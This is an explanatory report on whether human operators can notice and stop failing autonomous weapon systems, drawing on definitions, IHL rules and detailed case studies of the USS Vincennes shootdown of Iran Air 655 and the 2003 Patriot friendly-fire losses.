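# Human Operators' Ability to Detect and Correct Malfunction in Autonomous Weapon Systems

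## What an operator must do to catch a failing weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. The operator is whoever activates the weapon, supervises it or can stop it; the commander who orders its use is often someone else. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, chiefly to shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), cites an incomplete survey that found 49 of them, and notes that they generally run on simple rule-based software. Unlike the user of another weapon, the person who activates one does not know which particular object it will strike, or when, or where. That depends on what later enters the range of its sensors and matches a target profile, a stored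 description of what the weapon may attack. Many rules and military policies therefore rely on the operator to notice when the weapon has gone wrong and stop it.

Governments define autonomous weapons in slightly different ways. In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports. In Geneva, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is working on a definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), also requires that the weapon identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and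 it includes weapons whose target parameters an operator has set beforehand. None of this is binding law yet. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the states parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and left its legal nature open.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies. It binds the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out the rules that bear on them:

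- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

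### Where the human stands

People in the field classify weapons by the operator's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the machine finds and tracks a target and a person approves each attack. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission alone, but in practice the operator makes the final call to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon would call a weapon used this way semi-autonomous.

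With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless someone vetoes the attack. This is supervisory control, in which the machine performs the task while a person monitors it and may intervene. The best-known example is the Patriot air-defence missile, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch. The anti-personnel landmine is the oldest and crudest case. A modern one may be Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a cross between a missile and a drone) that Russia deployed in February 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence, whose account Just Security repeats, it can find, select and strike targets with no operator involvement, even where jamming prevents radio control. That account comes from an adversary, so the example needs better evidence before anyone relies on it heavily.

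The same weapon can switch between these arrangements. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone states that a human operator performs its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya with no data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which the maker disputes. Whichever account is correct, a supervisor on the loop can no longer intervene, and is therefore out of it, if a weapon keeps attacking after its data link drops.

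Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that American policy requires a human in the loop. A revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice follows the doctrine, more operators will watch for failures rather than approve shots.

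### Four ways to fail, and what each looks like

In *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) borrows a broad definition of failure from an earlier version of the American directive. The definition covers any loss of intended function, whatever the cause, including coding errors, broken communications, enemy decoys and situations nobody anticipated. UNIDIR adds that a failed system may keep functioning, but in a very different way. It helps the operator to know how each cause affects the display. On an air-defence console, for example, every aircraft in range appears as a symbol whose colour shows whether the weapon has classified it as friendly, unknown or hostile.

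A malfunction, meaning a fault in hardware, software or communications, is usually the easiest kind of failure to see. The operator may see a symbol freeze or jump across the screen, a sensor feed drop out, or an error message appear. But a coding error in the altitude calculation could produce a wrong number that looks plausible.

An autonomous weapon can misidentify a target even when every component is working as designed. Suppose an airliner's speed and course happen to fit the profile for a hostile aircraft. The screen shows the same hostile symbol it would show for a real attacker. No warning appears, because warnings indicate component malfunctions and there has been none. The operator cannot find the error by comparing the weapon's behaviour with the screen, because both rely on the same classification. A confidence score beside the symbol would help with borderline cases, but not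 with a false match that fits the profile well, because that match would score high.

A weapon can also fail because it is used outside the conditions its designers had in mind. The ICRC observes that a system that functions predictably in one environment may stop doing so when the environment changes or its users take it elsewhere. A battery tuned for open sea might perform badly beside a busy air corridor. The operator's screen may look crowded, symbols may flicker between classifications, or everything may look normal. Often the clue is off the screen, in an airline timetable or a report that civilians have moved in next to the target since the weapon was switched on. Some weapons shut themselves down when they meet circumstances beyond their programming, which reveals a failure the operator might otherwise miss, but this works only if the designers anticipated those circumstances.

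Enemy interference can imitate any of the above. Jamming, which drowns a receiver in noise, shows up as clutter or a dead link and could pass for an ordinary fault. Spoofing (feeding the sensors false signals) and decoys leave a clean screen with a convincing target on it. An operator who can see that something is wrong may therefore not know the cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. Restarting a receiver makes sense if it is faulty, but may be the worst thing to do in the middle of an attack that the enemy has prepared by jamming.

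### From cue to correction

The ICRC names three conditions for effective supervision: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a way to intervene. These conditions can be expanded into a sequence of five steps. The failure must produce a cue that a person can perceive. The operator must notice the cue, work out what it means, and decide to intervene. Finally, the means of intervention must work.

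Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed. UNIDIR gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where the instruments gave the operators the relevant readings, but the operators did not believe some of them because they contradicted their idea of how the plant could behave. The operators had the cues and noticed them, but failed at diagnosis. The decision whether to intervene also requires judgment. The ICRC warns that interrupting an autonomous system can sometimes be more dangerous than waiting. An operator who switches off an air-defence battery on a false suspicion leaves the people it protects exposed to any real attack.

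All of this has to fit into a limited time. The time budget runs from the first sign of failure that an operator could perceive to the last moment at which intervention still prevents harm. Correction is possible only if

noticing + diagnosis + decision + action + link delay < time available

where link delay is the time a command takes to reach the weapon. Some invented figures show how little slack there may be. A suspicious cue appears 20 seconds before the weapon fires. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice it, 8 to interpret it, 4 to decide and 1 to press the button, and the signal takes 1 second to arrive. That makes 19, and the attack stops with a second to spare. Add a ten-second call to a commander for permission and the weapon fires while they are still talking. The right-hand side depends partly on engineering: if the operator can destroy a missile in flight, the budget extends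 almost to impact, and if not it ends at launch. For a misidentification that gives no cue, the clock never starts, and a longer delay before firing buys nothing unless the operator uses it to look for information elsewhere.

Boulanin and colleagues note that militaries typically let these weapons fire on their own when the time between identifying a target and attacking it is too short for a human to manage. If that is why the weapons are autonomous, it is hard to see how an operator would have time to veto an attack.

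One reply is that the operator need not catch each shot. The ICRC distinguishes a low-level loop over specific functions from a planning loop over broader goals, and a supervisor who notices that the weapon is misreading aircraft can take it out of automatic mode before the next one arrives. This is a fair point, but it doesn't protect the aircraft that revealed the problem. The ICRC also suggests designing weapons so that an alert and a sufficient pause always come before an attack. That seems feasible against a slow or stationary target, but if a missile is seconds away, the ship might be lost because of the pause.

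Time is only one way for the chain to break, and modest losses at each stage add up quickly. Take 1,000 failures that do produce a visible cue, and suppose operators notice 80 per cent of them, correctly diagnose 70 per cent of those they notice, and stop the weapon in time in 60 per cent of those they diagnose. They notice 800, diagnose 560 and stop 336:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

Operators correct about one failure in three, although no single stage has a very low success rate. An alarm that nobody could miss would raise the first rate to 100 per cent, but the overall correction rate to only 42 per cent. If half of all failures give no cue, the original overall rate falls to about 17 per cent. These rates can be multiplied because each is conditional on success at the previous stage. One could not multiply a noticing rate from one experiment by a diagnosis rate from another, with different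 people and tasks, and expect the result to describe a real crew.

If two operators each had a 33.6 per cent chance of catching a failure and erred independently, at least one would catch it about 56 per cent of the time. Two people reading the same misleading display do not err independently, so the real gain from a second operator would be smaller. UNIDIR raises a related objection to redundancy in general: added safeguards make a system more complex and can encourage its operators to take risks.

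### What the operator needs

People are poor at monitoring machines. Boulanin and colleagues report that the more reliable people believe a system to be, the less likely they are to watch it properly. This is one source of automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Automation bias can produce an error of omission, where the operator does nothing because the machine gave no warning, or an error of commission, where the operator acts on a wrong output. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject correct machine advice. Boulanin and colleagues describe something close to it as "under-trust", which is common with systems that have a record of false alarms. Both tendencies distort situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Operators also tend to lose that awareness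 when the machine leaves them little to do, and regaining it uses up some of the time available to act.

Six needs follow from the chain: independent information, knowledge of the weapon's limits, time, a manageable workload, authority, and a control that works.

The operator first needs information about the target that does not depend on the weapon's own classification, such as a camera image, a voice on the radio or a civilian flight plan. Without it, there may be no sign that the weapon has misidentified the target. The ICRC says that machines lack any understanding of context and make mistakes a human never would. Such mistakes are worrying, but because a human would not make them, an operator with independent information might recognize them at a glance.

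To diagnose a fault from an odd symbol, an operator must know the weapon's limits. Knowing the failure rate is not enough, because it doesn't measure how well the user can predict what the weapon will do in a given place. Operators also have to learn from experience when to trust the machine and when to check it more closely. Machine learning makes this difficult for everyone. UNIDIR points out that even the people running such systems do not fully understand the logic a trained network has learned.

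The time an operator has to catch a failure depends on workload as well as the weapon's speed, because an operator who is busy with another screen notices late. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula for the number of people a team of robots needs: one for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. Four drones with one payload each would need nine people. Anduril describes its product as teams of autonomous systems "under the command of a single human operator". The formula is a rule of thumb and may well overstate how many people newer machines need, but one operator is far below its estimate.

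Authority means the operator may stop the weapon without first asking someone else, and without expecting punishment if the suspicion proves wrong. Boulanin and colleagues describe a psychological obstacle to using this authority, a "moral buffer", in which users come to treat the machine as a legitimate authority and shift responsibility for the outcome onto it. Operators who think this way do not feel obliged to intervene, even though they have the right to.

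The control has to reach the weapon and leave it in a safe state. For a gun on a ship, the control can be a physical switch. For a drone, it is a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. The operator's own side may also choose to give up the link. UNIDIR observes that a commander who wants surprise might value radio silence above an operator's ability to monitor the weapon and shut it down.

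## USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data, wrong human reading

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying a scheduled route from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter. Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis, a combat system that joins a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. Aegis can be set to fire without human action, but that morning the captain, Will Rogers, was in the loop and turned the firing key himself.

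The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation. The ship's tapes had recorded the aircraft's position, speed and altitude second by second, so Fogarty could compare them with what crew members remembered seeing and saying. Testimony from the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, agreed with the tapes on the aircraft's climb and its radio code. But analysts could not recover the console actions of Rogers and two of his senior officers, so the tapes do not show which aircraft's data those three called up.

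### Seven minutes

When the Airbus took off at 06:47 UTC, Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats. An operator labelled the new radar track "unknown, assumed enemy". According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating the ship's air defence had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor found no matching flight. The room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late.

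The table sets the recorded data beside what the crew reported. Ranges are in nautical miles.

| Time (UTC) | Range | Recorded altitude and speed | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just airborne | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft, 334 knots | F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft, about 350 knots | F-14; one officer says "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 ft, 360 knots | Descending, as one operator later remembered saying |
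| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft, 371 knots | Correct altitude until about 15 miles, then descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft, 385 knots | Descending and speeding up |

The aircraft really was speeding up, though gently. It never descended before the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The crew's radio warnings to the aircraft correctly gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Some crew members were therefore reading out increasing altitudes only a minute or two before others reported a dive.

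Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the officer who suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but he was also dealing with other problems. The forward gun had jammed at 06:50, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment across the control room. Fogarty estimated that Rogers made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of a possible air threat. The false report of a descent reached him only 20 to 30 seconds before he gave the order to fire.

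### Where the false readings came from

The F-14 identification began with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III. Aegis recorded only one code for the Airbus, Mode III 6760. But at about 06:50 the identification supervisor announced a Mode II code, 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

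The supervisor had read the code on a separate indicator. An operator sets this device to receive replies from a particular distance, and in 1988 the setting did not follow an aircraft as it moved. The supervisor selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time the Airbus flew towards the ship, but the indicator was still set to receive replies from near the airfield, which the Iranian military also used. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, though he could not establish which one. If he was right, the indicator displayed a genuine reply, but the equipment made it easy to attribute that reply to the Airbus because nothing warned the supervisor that it came from another aircraft.

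The tactical information coordinator, who passed updates about the air picture to the ship's senior officers, queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III, but he still became convinced that it was an F-14. He also reported that the aircraft was descending, which is harder to explain because his own console would have shown its altitude rising.

The large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers could not show altitude in real time. A smaller readout at each console gave it as a number, alongside course, speed, bearing and range. To see a climb, an operator had to remember one altitude and compare it with the next. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or might have called out only the range and been misunderstood. Two Navy medical specialists proposed another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person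 under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit the story they expect. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, found this the most reasonable explanation when he reviewed the report. The two accounts are compatible, since someone who expects an attacker to dive is more likely to mistake a falling number for its altitude.

Later events also distorted the crew's memories. One supervisor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles. The tapes show it falling through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles struck. The ship's report after the action recorded the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran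 Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his account with Fogarty's, which contradicted it on the descent, the speed and the corridor.

The aircraft's track number had also changed. Vincennes first reported the Airbus to other ships as track 4474, but soon afterwards the system tracked it as 4131. By 06:52, 4474 belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots in the ship's report. Anyone who called up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's data, and the tapes show that one operator did so for five seconds. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That does not exclude a person using the old number by mistake, and the console actions of three senior officers are missing from the record. But the distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet when the operator called it up, so this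 mistake would not easily account for reports of a dive to 7,800 feet.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark the year before, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, but a crew could easily learn from the challenges that a suspicious aircraft was almost always military. The Airbus pilots did not answer the warnings. Fogarty thought they were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency, and he criticised the standard warnings for not making clear which aircraft they addressed.

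### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Recent papers simplify the incident. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending, and that the crew did not seem to recognize this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, stating that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output, and presents this as an example of harm from algorithm aversion. It cites the 2024 paper, which in turn cites *The Human-Machine Team Failed Vincennes* (Tingle, 2018), a magazine article written thirty years after the event. The 2024 paper also cites the official investigation, but for the circumstances in which the crew was working.

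Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the investigation does not support the claim that the system identified it as civilian. Aegis also recorded a Mode III code, which could not establish that the aircraft was civilian because Iranian military aircraft used Mode III too and sometimes followed commercial routes. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Crew members supplied both the "unknown, assumed enemy" and "F-14" labels. Crowe wrote in his review that nobody had ever promoted Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to make that judgment.

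The 2024 paper itself describes a manual mode of Aegis, in which the user assigns each track an identity, and an automatic mode, for which it lists the identities friend, unknown and hostile, with no category for an airliner. The published investigation omits the settings Vincennes was using, so it does not rule out that part of the labelling was automatic. By Crowe's description, however, Aegis could not have identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

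A weaker version of the claim is defensible. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in his combat system. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable and paid little attention to the data. But Aegis had given no advice on the aircraft's identity for the crew to reject, so the incident should not count as algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues come closer to the official findings in an endnote to the 2024 paper, which mentions later research that pointed to the Aegis interface's design and confirmation bias.

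### Errors removed and errors added

Human judgment did delay the launch once. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but when it reached that distance and his air-defence adviser asked to engage, he waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He fired less than two minutes later, after his crew told him that the aircraft was diving at the ship when it was actually climbing.

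A human check can therefore introduce an error that the machine did not make. Let *e* be the share of cases a machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine classifies 1,000 aircraft and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer corrects 8 of those errors but also overturns 1 per cent of the 990 correct classifications, which is about 10. The review raises the total from 10 errors to about 12, even though the reviewer caught most of the machine's mistakes. The more accurate the machine, the less often a reviewer can overturn correct results if the review is to reduce errors overall. A navy would also weigh the harm from each kind of error, since missing an attacker and shooting down an airliner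 have different consequences.

Flight 655 might have been shot down even without a human in the loop. Aegis supplied measurements, but a person or a program still had to interpret them. An automatic rule to fire on any unidentified aircraft that approached the ship and ignored its warnings could also have destroyed the Airbus.

### Crew, display and command

The senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that the false altitude had settled the decision. He believed the crew would have kept treating the aircraft as a possible attacker even if nobody had called it an F-14, and that Rogers would have had to do the same. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view about the altitude seems more plausible. Rogers had been willing to wait at 20 miles with the F-14 label already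 in place, and the report of a dive was one of the few things that changed afterwards. But the aircraft was also much closer by then, and he was running out of time.

They also differed over blame. Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. Crist agreed that Rogers had acted correctly on what he knew, but issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, who could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names him as Commander Lustig. Crowe replied that nobody can double-check every report in the heat of battle, and had the letter withdrawn with the approval of the Secretary of Defense. His point is reasonable as a general rule, but a missile launch could depend on this report, and checking it required only a glance. Crowe himself recommended that a senior air-defence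 officer confirm such reports in future.

The way Rogers had organized the control room made such a check less likely. He had moved his most trusted air-defence officer into a wider role that included talking on the radio, and an inexperienced officer coordinated the ship's own air defence. Crist concluded that this removed a second check on the information, although he did not think Rogers could have foreseen it. The tactical information coordinator thought the inexperienced officer was weak and began to lead in his place, and the others accepted the coordinator's reports. Three of them supported his claim that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

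Aboard USS Sides, two operators judged the same aircraft to be a commercial flight. Their captain, David Carlson, decided it was no threat, in part because it would not pass close to his ship and he thought the F-14 was a poor weapon against ships. His crew had an easier task, since the aircraft was not heading for them and they were not in a gunfight.

The Navy said Aegis had performed as designed, but critics object to the design itself. *Machine Failing* (2024) accepts that people erred but argues that procurement officials and contractors, through their choices about software development, were central to how software added to the risk of an accident. The official recommendations support part of this criticism. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. Crowe added that the screens might show whether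 an aircraft was ascending or descending. Such a display would have shown Rogers the climb without anyone having to report it, but it would not have corrected the F-14 label.

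## The Patriot missile, 2003: two friendly aircraft shot down

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct measurements from their computer. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice displayed an enemy missile where there was none, and its crews believed the display. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

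### What a Patriot crew decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens. The battery reports to a battalion command post, where an officer called the tactical director oversees several batteries. Riggs (2004) spent weeks with a Patriot battalion and describes the work at those screens in *Blue On Blue*, a report for a Texas television station. An operator selects an object with a joystick and starts to work out whether it is a friend or an enemy.

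The computer first tries to classify each object. It follows the object as a track and compares the track's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. The classes include tactical ballistic missiles, which arc up and fall on a target on the ground, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. Failure to answer an IFF query counts towards a hostile classification, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The symbol on the screen shows the resulting classification. The operator has to open a separate display of track data to check whether the object is flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft.

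In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). An operator can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His main complaint about automatic mode is that it gives the crew few points at which to influence the computer's decisions.

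*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, on which Patriot's two modes are roughly adjacent. But when a crew is confused or slow, Patriot holds fire by default in semi-automatic mode and shoots by default in automatic mode.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered airspace, where a computer is much more likely to misclassify a track. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles came in too fast for operators to control each step of an engagement. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that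 war, but the Army came out of it confident in Patriot and kept using the automatic mode.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and engaged the track in self-defence. The Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet.

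Patriot misidentified the Tornado even though its computer applied its criteria as the programmers intended. They had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a Tornado starting its descent could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder did malfunction and did not reply. The board considered a power failure the most likely cause. The cockpit did not warn of every such failure, so the airmen had no way of knowing that they needed to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

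The Patriot crew had little independent information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but having them would not have helped if the transponder had lost all power, because it would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

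According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds, but in a passing remark about how fast crews must decide when facing ballistic missiles. The board's figure deserves more weight because the board investigated this incident and had access to the aircraft's data recorder and to witness statements. A minute was probably long enough to open the track data. Waiting might also have worked, because the board believed that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar.

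The board wrote that the crew launched the missile, but did not say which mode the system was in. Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were generally using automatic mode at the time. If this unit was, the crew may have decided only to let the launch go ahead.

Some early reports suggested that the dead airmen were at fault. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a claim that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft, and other press accounts said that its crew had failed to switch on the IFF. The British board rejected the claim about the IFF and found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures for its return. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of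 engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

In the campaign's one other friendly-fire incident involving Patriot, a Patriot battery was the target. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that on 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The F-16's pilot fired on the battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). In Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, one F-16 pilot complains that Patriot crews had been "locking us up on a regular basis" and is glad they have one radar fewer.

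### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. But if the computer was already tracking something it had classified as a ballistic missile, returning a launcher to ready would cause it to fire without any further order.

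Shortly after midnight on 2 April, White was flying over central Iraq with another F/A-18. The screen at Echo Battery showed a ballistic missile, launched from inside Iraq and predicted to hit the battery itself. Riggs had left the battery by then, so his account of that night comes from unnamed sources. They told him the symbol looked highly credible and did not resemble any of the false tracks soldiers had seen before.

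Central Command's investigators found that one battery had reported a missile to the battalion command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected it too and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the track was a missile, according to the summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

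The tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or did not remember, so the first available launcher fired. The track data would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs's sources say the missiles had left before anyone could check. They mention seconds but give no exact number.

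Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile, only a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. Patriot's newer PAC-3 missile has its own seeker, which takes over as it nears the target. On Hawley's account, the seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's aircraft instead. The accounts also differ on the order given. According to Central Command's summary, the command post ordered a launch, whereas Hawley writes that the director asked only for readiness.

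Hawley later discussed the incidents with the officer who led the Army's inquiry and with one of its technical specialists, so his account may draw on more information than a short public summary contains. But according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the events are very hard to reconstruct. If the track was false, the second battery and the command post may have provided little independent confirmation, because the same interference could have affected more than one radar, or hearing about a missile could have made the next crew more likely to accept one.

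The battalion already knew that its screens could show false missiles. Riggs had watched them appear repeatedly in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones. A battery in Jordan had experienced similar trouble, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

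### Two engagements in eleven

Hawley puts the rate of friendly fire at 18 per cent. American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft:

2 / 11 ≈ 0.18

The 18 per cent figure is based only on engagements. It counts the F/A-18 once, although the battery launched two missiles at it, and excludes the F-16 because Patriot never fired at it. The figure therefore cannot show how often Patriot misclassified a track or how often its crews noticed. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is right, nearly all of them ended without a launch, and the figure leaves out every case in which an operator recognized the error.

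The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, looked at the numbers differently. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With so few real targets, even a very accurate classifier will produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose that one sortie in 10,000 gave rise to a convincing missile symbol. The campaign would then produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones:

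4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 0.31

If the computer mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, almost a third of the missile symbols would be wrong. That rate is hypothetical, and many sorties never came near a Patriot radar, but the calculation shows why an instruction to trust the system was inappropriate for this war. The Board thought a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, in which a much larger share of the tracks would be hostile.

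### The Army Research Laboratory's inquiry

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked a question that reached Hawley by email: "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the operators' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

Vane wanted an explanation of how the Army had reached a position in which such incidents were almost inevitable, not another reconstruction of what each operator had done. Hawley's team spent most of that summer and autumn reading documents from the official boards of inquiry, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and observing crews in training and operations.

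This was a case study of two known failures, and Hawley describes no comparison with crews that had avoided them. He was also not neutral, having written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence and argued unsuccessfully against relying on Patriot's automatic mode. But those earlier warnings also show that his criticism was not just hindsight. One of the Army's investigators told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

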